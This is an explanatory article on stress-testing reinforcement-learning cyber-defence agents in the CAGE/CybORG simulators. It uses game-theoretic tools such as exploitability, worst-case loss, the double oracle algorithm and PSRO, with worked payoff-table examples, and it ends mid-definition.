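# Testing learned cyber-defence agents with the double oracle algorithm

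## Learned cyber-defence agents and why fixed attackers are a weak test

Autonomous cyber defence aims to have software respond to network intrusions. A defence agent reads a network's alerts, judges which machines an intruder may have reached, and then inspects a machine, evicts the intruder, reinstalls a server from a clean copy or plants a decoy. The main argument for it is speed, since an intrusion can cross a network in minutes and most alerts are noise. Companies already automate part of the job with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature is detected. Researchers would like the response rule to be learned instead, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production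 use whose response policy was learned this way.

An agent cannot train on live intrusions in a working network, so it trains in a simulator, which needs an attacker. A white paper from the consultancy Frazer-Nash uses the term "autonomous cyber operations" for developing automated attackers and defenders in parallel and having them fight each other in a game. Researchers call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions from observations, and an episode is one complete simulated run of the network under a fixed pair of policies. Most published scores come from episodes against hand-written attackers, and a defender can do well against these for reasons that have little to do with security.

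### CAGE Challenge 2

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of public competitions from the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries. All of them run on the same simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which researchers still use heavily. Its network serves a factory and has three subnets: one for user machines, one for enterprise servers, and one for the operational hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts every episode with root access (full control) on one user machine. Its goal is to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

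To get there, the attacker repeatedly finds the machines on a subnet, identifies the services running on one of them, exploits a weakness in one of those services, and escalates its access to root. Exploitation usually gives only user-level access, with a small chance of immediate root access. Escalation then always succeeds unless the defender evicts the attacker first, so the defender has little time to act. On the operational server, the attacker can also use the Impact action, which does the damage.

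The defender picks one action per time step. Monitor scans the whole network, while Analyse examines one machine in more detail. Decoy actions set up fake services, which take the defender one step to place and usually take the attacker at least two to recognise as fake. Remove evicts an attacker with user-level access but fails against one with root access. Restore evicts any attacker by returning the machine to a clean state, which interrupts whatever the machine was doing. There are 145 actions in all, made up of eleven kinds that can each target any of 13 machines, plus Monitor and Sleep (do nothing), which need no target.

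At every step the defender receives the reward

$$R_t = -0.1\,(h_t - 1) - s_t - B_t - 10\,I_t$$

where $h_t$ and $s_t$ count the hosts and servers on which the attacker has root, $B_t$ is 1 if the defender used Restore, and $I_t$ is 1 if Impact succeeded. The "minus 1" forgives the initial foothold, which the defender has no means of removing. Suppose the attacker holds root on the foothold, two more user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender spends the step on a Restore. The step costs 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. A successful Impact costs 10 on its own. Nothing earns a positive reward, so the best possible total for an episode is zero.

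The defenders face two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line is given the network's layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the network and tries to gain privileged access to every machine on a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. Nearly every entry passed this test. The organisers ran each entry against each script for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps).

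*CAGE Challenge 4* replaces the single defender with a team whose members each guard their own part of a larger military network. The network consists of four smaller ones, and the simulator randomises the number of machines in each security zone and the services they run. Frazer-Nash (2024) used a separate simulator, PrimAITE, to pair attackers with defenders and produce a payoff table that illustrates the kind of analysis described below.

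### How a defender learns

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation $o$, draws an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$, and receives a reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities, which are called the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at or slightly below 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards if it keeps to its policy. This is useful in CAGE 2 because the heavily penalised event, an Impact, comes long after the mistakes that allowed it, and a value function can identify a bad position before the penalty occurs.

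The defender never sees the true state of the network, so researchers call the problem partially observed. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes the defender's observations as host alerts and session telemetry, and both can miss attacks. A machine with no alerts may be clean, or it may have been exploited without detection. *CybORG++* (2024) also reports a bug in the CAGE 2 simulator that hid some exploits from the defender. Because observations are incomplete, the latest one is rarely enough to act on, and agents do better if they keep some record of what has happened so far.

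While the attacker's policy stays fixed, its behaviour is part of the environment in which the defender trains, like the chance that an exploit fails. This makes training an ordinary one-player problem, which optimises the defender's policy against the attacker's behaviour as it would against any other regularity in the environment.

Most of the defenders discussed here learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO trains two things together: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action taken, the algorithm computes an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, the amount by which things turned out better than the critic expected, and it then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less. The risk is that one noisy batch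 pushes the policy too far. PPO guards against this by tracking the ratio $\rho_t$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximising the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

so that the algorithm gains nothing by pushing the ratio further than a small margin $\epsilon$ (often 0.2) in the direction the advantage favours. Then it discards the batch and plays another. This takes millions of time steps, and it ends with a policy that further training no longer improves much, which is a weaker thing than the best policy. Five of the six CAGE 2 entries that relied on a single learned network used PPO. At 100 steps against B-line their average losses ran from about 17 points to about 54.

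### Fitting the script

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, object that the CAGE challenges rank entries against the same scripted attackers that the entrants train on. The published CAGE 2 results bear them out to a fair degree. These are average losses per 100-step episode for four of the entries, as 95% confidence intervals, from Kiely and colleagues:

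| Entry | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (several PPO policies with a selector, plus hand-written rules) | 13.51 to 14.01 | 16.35 to 16.84 |
| Agent 2 (PPO policies that vote) | 11.01 to 11.78 | 19.05 to 19.71 |
| Agent 14 (several PPO policies with a selector) | 17.12 to 17.75 | 56.19 to 59.25 |
| Agent 16 (single PPO policy) | 51.14 to 56.88 | 26.75 to 30.62 |

Agent 14 loses more than three times as much to Meander as to B-line, while Agent 16 loses more to B-line. The network, the actions and the reward are the same in both columns, so skill against one scripted attacker doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

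The best entries dealt with this by working out which scripted attacker they were facing. In the class that did best overall, a selector identifies the attacker and then hands control to a policy trained against it. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, used a "fingerprinting" function to do this. Meander tries every machine on the subnet while B-line goes straight for the next one on its route, so the selector can soon tell them apart from the alerts and choose a policy trained for the moves that follow. Agent 2 had no separate selector but also learned to respond differently to each attacker. It relied heavily on one type of decoy against B-line, which persists with its planned route, but spread its decoys widely and restored machines more often against Meander.

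Good human defenders also recognise their opponents, but the learned defender's whole performance depends on the attacker not changing its behaviour. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes RedSwitch, a further script by Potteiger and colleagues that begins as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. A defender that identified its attacker only once, from the opening moves, would run the wrong specialist from the switch until the end of the episode. Training a single policy against every script avoids this failure, but Kiely and colleagues note that such a generalist does worse against each attacker than the specialist for that attacker does, and it has still trained only against the listed scripts.

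Rice and colleagues measured how a modest change to the attacker's script affects defenders in CAGE 4. The standard attacker picks its next action from a table of probabilities. On a machine where it has root but has not finished exploring, it explores further 50% of the time and takes each of two damaging actions, Impact and DegradeServices, 25% of the time. They rewrote the table by hand, without learning or search, so that the attacker explores 5% of the time in that position and does damage the other 95%, reaches root faster, and keeps returning to machines it already controls. The average loss per episode rose from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL Expert, the two reference defenders.

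Some of the sixfold rise would happen to any defender, because the rewritten attacker spends more of its time on actions that lose the defender points. To separate the effect of a harsher attacker from the effect of defenders having fitted the old one, we would need to know how well the best possible defender does against the new attacker and how badly the best possible attacker could hurt the old defenders, both of which have names in game theory.

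### The terms of the game

Write $b$ for a defender policy and $r$ for an attacker policy. In this kind of analysis a whole policy counts as one strategy, so the "move" in the game is the choice of a policy before the episode starts. The payoff is the defender's expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G(b, r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big]$$

The game is zero-sum if whatever one side loses the other gains:

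$$G_{\text{red}}(b, r) = -\,G(b, r)$$

Palmer and colleagues make the game zero-sum by setting the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's. This modelling choice is slightly odd, because it gives the attacker a point for provoking an unnecessary Restore, and a real intruder gets nothing out of one. But it also makes the attacker as hostile as the defender's scoring allows, which suits a stress test.

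A small example with invented numbers helps with the remaining terms. Two defenders face two attackers, and the entries are the defender's losses.

| | Direct attacker | Sweeping attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 10 | 40 |
| Defender B | 30 | 20 |

A mixture is a set of policies with a probability for each; a random draw at the start of the episode picks the one that plays. If the defender's mixture $\mu_B$ gives policy $b$ the probability $\mu_B(b)$, and likewise for the attacker, the payoff is the weighted average

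$$G(\mu_B, \mu_R) = \sum_{b}\sum_{r} \mu_B(b)\,\mu_R(r)\,G(b, r)$$

A defender that plays A a quarter of the time and B otherwise loses 25 on average to either attacker.

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. For the attacker, which wants the defender's payoff as low as possible, it is

$$r^{*} \in \arg\min_{r}\, G(\mu_B, r)$$

and for the defender the same with a maximum over $b$. Against Defender B alone, the attacker's best response is the direct attack.

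A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures from which neither side gains by switching alone. For every $b$ and every $r$,

$$G(b, \mu_R^{*}) \;\le\; G(\mu_B^{*}, \mu_R^{*}) \;\le\; G(\mu_B^{*}, r)$$

In the example, the defender's mixture of one quarter and three quarters forms an equilibrium with an attacker that chooses each attack half the time. If only one side changes its strategy, the loss stays at 25.

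Exploitability is the gain an opponent makes by switching from its current mixture to a best response. For the defender's mixture,

$$E_B = G(\mu_B, \mu_R) - \min_{r} G(\mu_B, r)$$

If Defender B currently faces the sweeping attacker it loses 20. The attacker can raise that to 30 by going direct, so B's exploitability is 10. The equilibrium gap adds up both sides' gains:

$$E_B + E_R = \max_{b} G(b, \mu_R) - \min_{r} G(\mu_B, r)$$

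Here the defender cannot gain by switching strategy, because B is already the best response to a sweeping attack. The gap is also 10, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Worst-case loss is what a defender loses against the attacker's best response to it, regardless of what the attacker is doing at the moment:

$$L(\mu_B) = -\min_{r} G(\mu_B, r)$$

It is 40 for Defender A, 30 for Defender B and 25 for the mixture, so choosing between the two defenders at random protects better than using either alone. This number matters most when deciding whether to deploy a defender, since exploitability can be small just because the current attacker is already doing nearly all the damage it can.

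All of these quantities depend on which policies the minimum and maximum range over. In the CAGE 2 results at 100 steps, Agent 1 loses less to Meander than any other entry does, and it loses more to Meander than to B-line. If the published entries and the challenge's scripts were the only policies, Agent 1 against Meander would therefore be a Nash equilibrium, with an equilibrium gap of zero and a worst-case loss of about 17. The game that allows each side only the policies found so far is called the restricted game. Here it includes only three attackers, so its equilibrium doesn't rule out another attacker that would make Agent 1 lose more than 17 points.

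The full game contains every policy that a neural network could represent, and no formula gives the payoff for any pair of them. The only way to estimate $G(b, r)$ is to run the simulator many times with $b$ against $r$ and average the results. The analysis is therefore empirical, and its payoffs carry sampling error. Best responses also have to be found by training, which only approximates them. The damage done by a learned attacker is therefore evidence of how bad an attack can be, but a better attacker might do more.

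Palmer and colleagues applied this approach to learned cyber defence in January 2025, and believe they were the first to analyse current defenders this way. They used the double oracle algorithm, which enlarges the restricted game by having each side learn responses to the other. They also extended it to multiple response oracles, in which several learning methods propose responses for the same side. They tested on CAGE Challenges 2 and 4. The consultancy Frazer-Nash funded the research on behalf of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, as part of the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. In a 2024 poster, Frazer-Nash credits the defence company BAE Systems with the multiple-oracle framework.

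## The double oracle algorithm, step by step

Adding attackers to the restricted game makes the test harder, but an analyst who adds them without a rule could add hundreds and still miss the most damaging one. The double oracle algorithm chooses what to add by first solving the restricted game. Then, for each side, it finds the best response to the other side's mixture out of all possible policies. It adds these two responses and solves the enlarged game.

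McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) devised the double oracle algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that must cross a building while an adversary watches through hidden sensors. The adversary picks the sensor positions and the robot picks a path, each without seeing the other's choice. There are too many paths to list, but if the robot knew how likely each sensor position was, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm would quickly find the path that exposes it least. Dijkstra's algorithm is then the robot's oracle, the paper's term for a procedure that returns a best response. In a simpler version of the method, only the robot has an oracle, and the table holds every possible sensor placement. Two sensors and 100 places to put them already make 4,950 placements, so McMahan and colleagues gave the adversary an oracle as well.

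### The algorithm

Let $\ell(b, r) = -G(b, r)$ be the defender's expected loss, which the defender tries to minimise and the attacker tries to maximise. Let $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{R}$ be the sets of all defender and attacker policies, and let $\mathcal{B}_k$ and $\mathcal{R}_k$ be the sets of policies in the restricted game at round $k$.

1. Start with any one defender and any one attacker.
2. Solve the restricted game. This gives a defender mixture $\mu_B^k$, an attacker mixture $\mu_R^k$ and a restricted value $v_k$, the defender's expected loss when both sides play these mixtures.
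3. Find the defender's best response to $\mu_R^k$ among all the policies in $\mathcal{B}$. Call it $b_k$ and its loss $\underline{v}_k = \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \ell(b, \mu_R^k)$.
4. Find the attacker's best response to $\mu_B^k$ among all the policies in $\mathcal{R}$. Call it $r_k$ and the loss it inflicts $\overline{v}_k = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(\mu_B^k, r)$.
5. If the restricted game already contains both $b_k$ and $r_k$, stop and return the two mixtures.
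6. Otherwise add whichever of them is new and go back to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 search the full sets, which is how policies that nobody thought of enter the analysis. The two steps don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, solves the restricted game in step 2. For the defender it is

$$\min_{\mu,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_k} \mu(b)\,\ell(b, r) \le v \;\;\text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}_k, \quad \sum_{b \in \mathcal{B}_k} \mu(b) = 1, \quad \mu(b) \ge 0$$

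Here $v$ is a ceiling on the defender's loss. Each attacker in the restricted game contributes one constraint, which keeps the loss to that attacker under the ceiling, and the program pushes the ceiling as low as the constraints allow. The attacker's mixture solves the mirror-image program, which raises a floor under the loss:

$$\max_{\nu,\,w}\; w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k} \nu(r)\,\ell(b, r) \ge w \;\;\text{for every } b \in \mathcal{B}_k, \quad \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k} \nu(r) = 1, \quad \nu(r) \ge 0$$

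By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest ceiling and the highest floor both equal $v_k$. In practice, solving one linear program is enough, because a solver that finds one side's mixture also returns the other side's as the dual variables of the constraints. An attacker that causes the defender a smaller loss than the ceiling gets probability zero.

This is the easy part of the loop as long as the game is zero-sum. A linear program can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the table, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is hard, as *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes. Palmer and colleagues therefore have a second reason, besides the stress test, to make the attacker's reward the negative of the defender's.

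### Why it stops at an equilibrium

The value of the full game, $v^*$, is the loss at which the defender's best guarantee meets the attacker's:

$$v^* = \min_{\mu_B} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(\mu_B, r) = \max_{\mu_R} \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \ell(b, \mu_R)$$

Nobody knows $v^*$ while the algorithm is running, but the two best responses bracket it in every round:

$$\underline{v}_k \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; \overline{v}_k$$

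The right-hand inequality holds because $v^*$ is the smallest worst-case loss that any defender mixture can achieve, and $\overline{v}_k$ is the worst-case loss of the current defender mixture $\mu_B^k$. The left-hand inequality holds because $v^*$ is also the largest loss that any attacker mixture can force on every defender, and $\underline{v}_k$ is the loss that the current attacker mixture forces.

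The width of the bracket, $\overline{v}_k - \underline{v}_k$, is the equilibrium gap. McMahan and colleagues recommend stopping once it falls below a chosen tolerance, because the gap limits how far the current answer can be from $v^*$. Bounds from earlier rounds stay valid, so an analyst can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far. The restricted value $v_k$ also lies inside the bracket, but it can be above or below $v^*$, so it is not a bound.

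Suppose a round adds no policies because the restricted game already contains both best responses. At an equilibrium of the restricted game, no defender in it can lose less than $v_k$ against the attacker's mixture. Since $b_k$ is one of those defenders, $\underline{v}_k = v_k$. The same argument for the attacker gives $\overline{v}_k = v_k$. The gap is therefore zero, so neither side can gain by switching to any policy in the full sets, which makes the two mixtures a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

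If the policy sets are finite, the algorithm must eventually reach a round that adds no policy, because each earlier round adds at least one. With $m$ defender policies and $n$ attacker policies in total, it stops within $m + n - 1$ rounds.

The policy sets in cyber defence are technically finite, but enormous. McMahan and colleagues count only deterministic policies, since a policy that randomises its actions amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones. An episode of fixed length with finitely many possible observations allows only finitely many deterministic policies. Even if a CAGE 2 defender ignored its observations and followed a fixed list of 30 actions, there would be $145^{30}$ possible lists, or about $7 \times 10^{64}$. The proof guarantees that the algorithm ends but gives no useful bound on how long it takes, and *Exponential Lower Bounds* shows that the worst case is exponential.

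The algorithm is practical when a good mixture needs only a few policies. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues' version finished in 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for a linear program covering the whole game. It adds at most one placement per round, so it added fewer than 50 of the 328. Most paths through a building take pointless detours, so a robot never needs them and the best responses never include them.

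All of this assumes exact best responses, which learned responses only approximate. But *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every response falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$, the algorithm ends at mixtures from which neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$.

### A worked example

Here is a game with three policies on each side, small enough to solve by hand. The entries are the defender's losses, and the numbers are invented.

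| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| D3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In round 1, the restricted game holds only D1 and A1, so its value is 2. The attacker looks along D1's row and finds that A2 would inflict 6. The defender looks down A1's column and finds nothing better than D1. The bracket runs from 2 to 6, a gap of 4, and A2 is added to the restricted game.

**Round 2.** D1 is still the only defender, so the attacker puts all its probability on A2 and the value rises to 6. No attacker does better than A2 against D1, but the defender could cut its loss from 6 to 1 by playing D2. The gap is therefore 5, and D2 joins the defender's strategy set.

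**Round 3.** Each side now has two strategies. If the defender plays D1 with probability $p$ and D2 otherwise, it loses $7 - 5p$ to A1 and $1 + 5p$ to A2. It minimises the larger loss by making the two equal, at $p = 0.6$, where it loses 4. The same reasoning for the attacker gives an even split between A1 and A2. A3 would inflict $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4$ against the defender's mixture. D3 would lose 4.5 against the attacker's mixture, more than the current 4, so the defender has no reason to switch to it. The gap is only 0.4, and the attacker adds A3.

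**Round 4.** The defender adjusts to A3 by playing D1 more often, with probability 2/3. It now loses 4.33 to A2 and to A3 but only 3.67 to A1, so the attacker stops playing A1 and plays A2 with probability 1/6 and A3 with probability 5/6. D3 loses only $4/6 + 5/6 = 1.5$ against that combination. The gap jumps to 2.83, and the defender adds D3.

**Round 5.** Every policy is now in the game. The linear program gives the defender a mixture of D1, D2 and D3 with probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which loses 4.05 against each attacker. Against A1, for instance, the loss is $0.55 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 7 + 0.10 \times 5 = 4.05$. The attacker plays A1, A2 and A3 with probabilities 0.425, 0.45 and 0.125, and each defender loses 4.05 against that mixture. The gap is zero, so the algorithm stops.

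| Round | Restricted value | Defender's best-response loss (lower bound) | Defender's worst-case loss (upper bound) | Equilibrium gap | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | A2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | D2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 | A3 |
| 4 | 4.33 | 1.5 | 4.33 | 2.83 | D3 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 | none |

Five rounds is the most that a game of this size can take, because this equilibrium needs every policy. Rock-paper-scissors has the same property.

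### Reading the gap and the worst-case loss

The gap in the example goes 4, 5, 0.4, 2.83, 0, which shows that it can grow again after nearly closing. The defender still improved between rounds 3 and 4, with its worst-case loss falling from 4.4 to 4.33. The whole increase in the gap comes from the attacker's side, which moved most of its probability to A3 before the game contained the defender that beats A3. The best bounds found so far don't widen when the gap grows, and after round 4 they put the true value between 4 and 4.33.

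The defender's own worst-case loss never rose, but the algorithm does not guarantee this. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, construct a three-strategy game in which the gap goes from 2 to 4 after one round, and a nine-strategy game in which it rises in every round except the last. The gap can also rise with learned responses, and in a simple continuous-action game their learned version of double oracle needed roughly five million episodes to return to the gap it had at its random start. Analysts of large games nearly always stop before the algorithm finishes, so their last mixture may be worse than an earlier one.

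In McAleer and colleagues' remedy, each side still mixes only the policies it has found, but it chooses the mixture that is least exploitable by any policy the opponent could play, whether or not the restricted game contains that policy. The gap then never rises. In round 4 of the example, this rule would leave the defender's mixture as it is and move the attacker to the final equilibrium mixture, since the attacker already has all three of its policies. The gap would be 0.28 instead of 2.83. However, solving the restricted game now requires best responses too, which takes too much computation in a large game. Their practical version therefore updates the mixture while a response is still training, and gives up the guarantee that the gap never rises. Steady progress also isn't necessarily faster. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field by Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024),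 reports that training against the least exploitable mixture sometimes does worse than the alternatives.

The example also shows why an analyst should report worst-case loss as well as exploitability. The defender plays D1 in both of the first two rounds, so its worst-case loss stays at 6. Its exploitability still falls from 4 to zero, because by round 2 the attacker is already inflicting that loss and gains nothing by switching. At the final equilibrium, the defender's exploitability is also zero, but its worst-case loss is only 4.05.

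Papers also define "exploitability" differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. McAleer and colleagues use the word for the equilibrium gap, while *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses it for the larger of the two sides' gains. The definitions agree throughout the example because only one side can gain in any round, but when both sides can gain equally, the first figure is twice the second.

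### Why training both sides at once can go in circles

Training each side against only the other's latest policy would be simpler, because it needs no table or linear program, but it can cycle forever. In the example, an attacker that trains against D1 finds A2. A defender that trains against A2 finds D2, the attacker responds with A1, and the best defender against A1 is D1 again.

Every training run in this loop succeeds, and the defender's training curves look excellent because its loss falls from 6 to 1 in one run and from 7 to 2 in the next. But the defender only ever uses D1, which can lose 6, or D2, which can lose 7. The loop never produces D3, whose worst-case loss of 5 is the lowest of any single defender policy, or the attacker's A3.

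Smaller steps don't remove the problem. Suppose the defender has only D1 and D2, the attacker has only A1 and A2, and both learn at the same time by gradually shifting their probabilities. The defender moves towards D1 whenever the attacker plays A1 more than half the time, and towards D2 otherwise. The attacker moves towards A2 whenever the defender plays D1 more than 60% of the time, and towards A1 otherwise. Each side reverses direction when the other's probabilities cross the threshold, so the pair can circle the equilibrium without settling on it.

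Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a critic's estimates of how well situations turn out are based on the opponent that produced its training data. If that opponent is also learning, the estimates are out of date by the time the policy uses them. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) list this among the obstacles to training attackers and defenders together on large networks. The usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning also assume an environment whose rules don't change, so they don't apply when the opponent is learning.

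Double oracle avoids both problems by freezing the opponent's mixture while one side trains and keeping old policies in the table afterwards. With the mixture frozen, the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem. In the example, A1 is still in the table when D2 enters in round 3. Putting all the defender's probability on D2 would let A1 inflict a loss of 7, so the linear program mixes D1 and D2, which limits the loss to 4 against either known attacker. An organisation that deployed only the newest policy, D2, would lose this protection, because D2 alone still loses 7 to A1.

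### From double oracle to PSRO

McMahan and colleagues could use exact oracles because their robot cannot tell when a sensor is watching it. They kept this assumption deliberately, because a robot that could observe its exposure and change course would face a partially observed problem, for which they had no efficient method. A cyber defender does face such a problem, and no equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm exists for it.

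A way around this eventually came from separate work on markets. Around 2001, William Walsh and then a group at IBM began to study bidding and pricing games too complicated to write down as equations. They wrote a few plausible trading strategies by hand, simulated them against one another, put the average results in a table and looked for equilibria of the table. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed this into a general method called empirical game-theoretic analysis. They used it for years on the Trading Agent Competition, a series of simulated markets in which research teams enter automated traders. One of these studies explained why the 2003 tournament had bouts of ruinous price cutting.

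The weakness was the list of hand-written strategies, because an equilibrium among them might no longer hold once somebody wrote a better one. In 2006 Steve Phelps and colleagues began to automate the search for better strategies with a genetic algorithm. In 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train new traders against the current equilibrium, and these beat the hand-written ones. Wellman and colleagues later described that work as double oracle with a learned oracle.

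*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to deep neural networks and named the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts each side with a policy that acts at random. In each round, it trains a new policy for each side over many episodes, drawing an opponent from the other side's mixture for each episode. It then simulates the new policies against all the old ones to fill in the missing entries of the payoff table, and computes new mixtures.

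PSRO also leaves open how to compute those mixtures, which determine what the next policies train against. If the mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, PSRO is double oracle. If all the probability goes on the opponent's newest policy, PSRO is iterated best response, the circular scheme from the previous section. If every policy so far gets equal probability, PSRO is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play.

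Lanctot and colleagues wanted this freedom because they doubted that the equilibrium is always the best thing to train against. Round 4 of the example shows why. D3 enters as the best response to an attacker that plays only A2 and A3, but it loses 5 to A1. With exact responses this does no lasting harm, because the loss is recorded in the table and the next mixture accounts for it. But a neural network trained against that mixture would have no experience of A1, so its behaviour against A1 would be largely arbitrary. One of their alternatives therefore gives every old policy at least a small chance of appearing in training. Seven years later, after many more proposals, Wellman and colleagues still found no general answer to which mixture works best.

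Wright (2019), in *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics*, applied the method to network security, running double oracle with deep reinforcement learning for dozens of rounds on attack-graph games. An attack graph maps which footholds in a computer system give access to which others, so these games are more abstract than CybORG. Wright's learned attackers and defenders were more stable than the strategies in earlier studies of these games, meaning it was harder to find a way for either side to gain by switching strategies. He also tried a variant that trains each new policy partly against earlier opponents, to address the concern about narrow training that Lanctot and colleagues had raised.

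## Learning best responses with deep reinforcement learning

PSRO replaces each exact oracle with a training run. The run always produces a policy, but the analyst cannot directly measure how far that policy falls short of the best response. This matters most at the end of the loop, when a run may find no improvement either because the players have reached an equilibrium or because training failed.

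### Training against a frozen mixture

While the defender trains, the attacker draws one policy from its frozen mixture $\mu_R$ at the start of each episode and plays it to the end. The defender doesn't know which policy it is facing and sees only its usual alerts. Over many episodes, its average payoff approaches $G(b, \mu_R)$, which is what a best response maximises, so PPO or any other single-agent method works without modification. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019), which pairs double oracle with deep Q-learning, claims that a learner can train this way without overfitting to the opponent's policies. That seems too optimistic. Wright cites earlier findings that deep reinforcement-learning agents do worse against unfamiliar opponents, even ones from another run of the same training procedure.

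The hidden draw gives the defender something to work out besides the state of the network. If $h_t$ is everything it has observed and done up to step $t$, the probability that it is facing attacker $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\mu_R(r)\,P(h_t \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \mu_R(r')\,P(h_t \mid r')}$$

Suppose a mixture is half direct attacker and half sweeping attacker, and early alerts on two machines in the same subnet occur in 80% of episodes with the sweeping attacker and 20% with the direct one. A defender that sees those alerts should put the chance of a sweeping attack at 80% and prepare mainly for that. A network with some memory can learn to respond this way without calculating the probability explicitly. This resembles the fingerprinting in the winning CAGE 2 entry, except that here one policy both identifies the attacker and defends against it.

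### Deciding whether the new policy is an improvement

Training stops after a set number of steps. The analyst then freezes the new policy, switches off its random exploration, and tests it in fresh episodes against the same mixture. The test uses the payoff of the game itself, without any discounting or bonus rewards that helped with training. For a new attacker policy, the measured gain over $n$ test episodes with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ is

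$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the restricted value. Even if $v_k$ is known exactly, the gain has a standard error of about $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses from one episode to the next.

In round 3 of the worked example, A3 has a true gain of 0.4. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 5. After 400 episodes the standard error is 0.25, and a conventional test with a 5% chance of accepting a worthless policy would reject A3 slightly more than half the time. With 1,600 episodes the same test would accept it about 94% of the time.

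An analyst could instead accept any policy with a positive measured gain. This lets in about half of the policies whose true gain is zero, but they do little harm beyond enlarging the payoff table, since the solver can give them zero probability. Rejecting a real improvement is worse because it can end the loop. Wright uses this rule, with 400 simulated games for each pairing of a new policy with an opponent's policy. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which applies double oracle to prioritising security alerts, makes the same comparison and stops when neither side's new policy does better than that side's current mixture.

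Choosing the highest-scoring of several snapshots of a network biases its score upward. If four snapshots are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.25, the highest score will be about 0.26 too high on average. The analyst therefore needs to test the chosen snapshot again on new episodes.

### What survives of the guarantee

With exact oracles, the loop can stop only at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) works out what replaces this guarantee when responses are approximate. The paper studies generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to tell it from real data, but its definitions apply to any finite zero-sum game.

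Let $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ be the set of attacker policies that the attacker's learner is able to find with its budget, and $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}$ the same for the defender. A resource-bounded best response is the best policy in that smaller set. A resource-bounded Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures from which neither side gains by switching to its resource-bounded best response:

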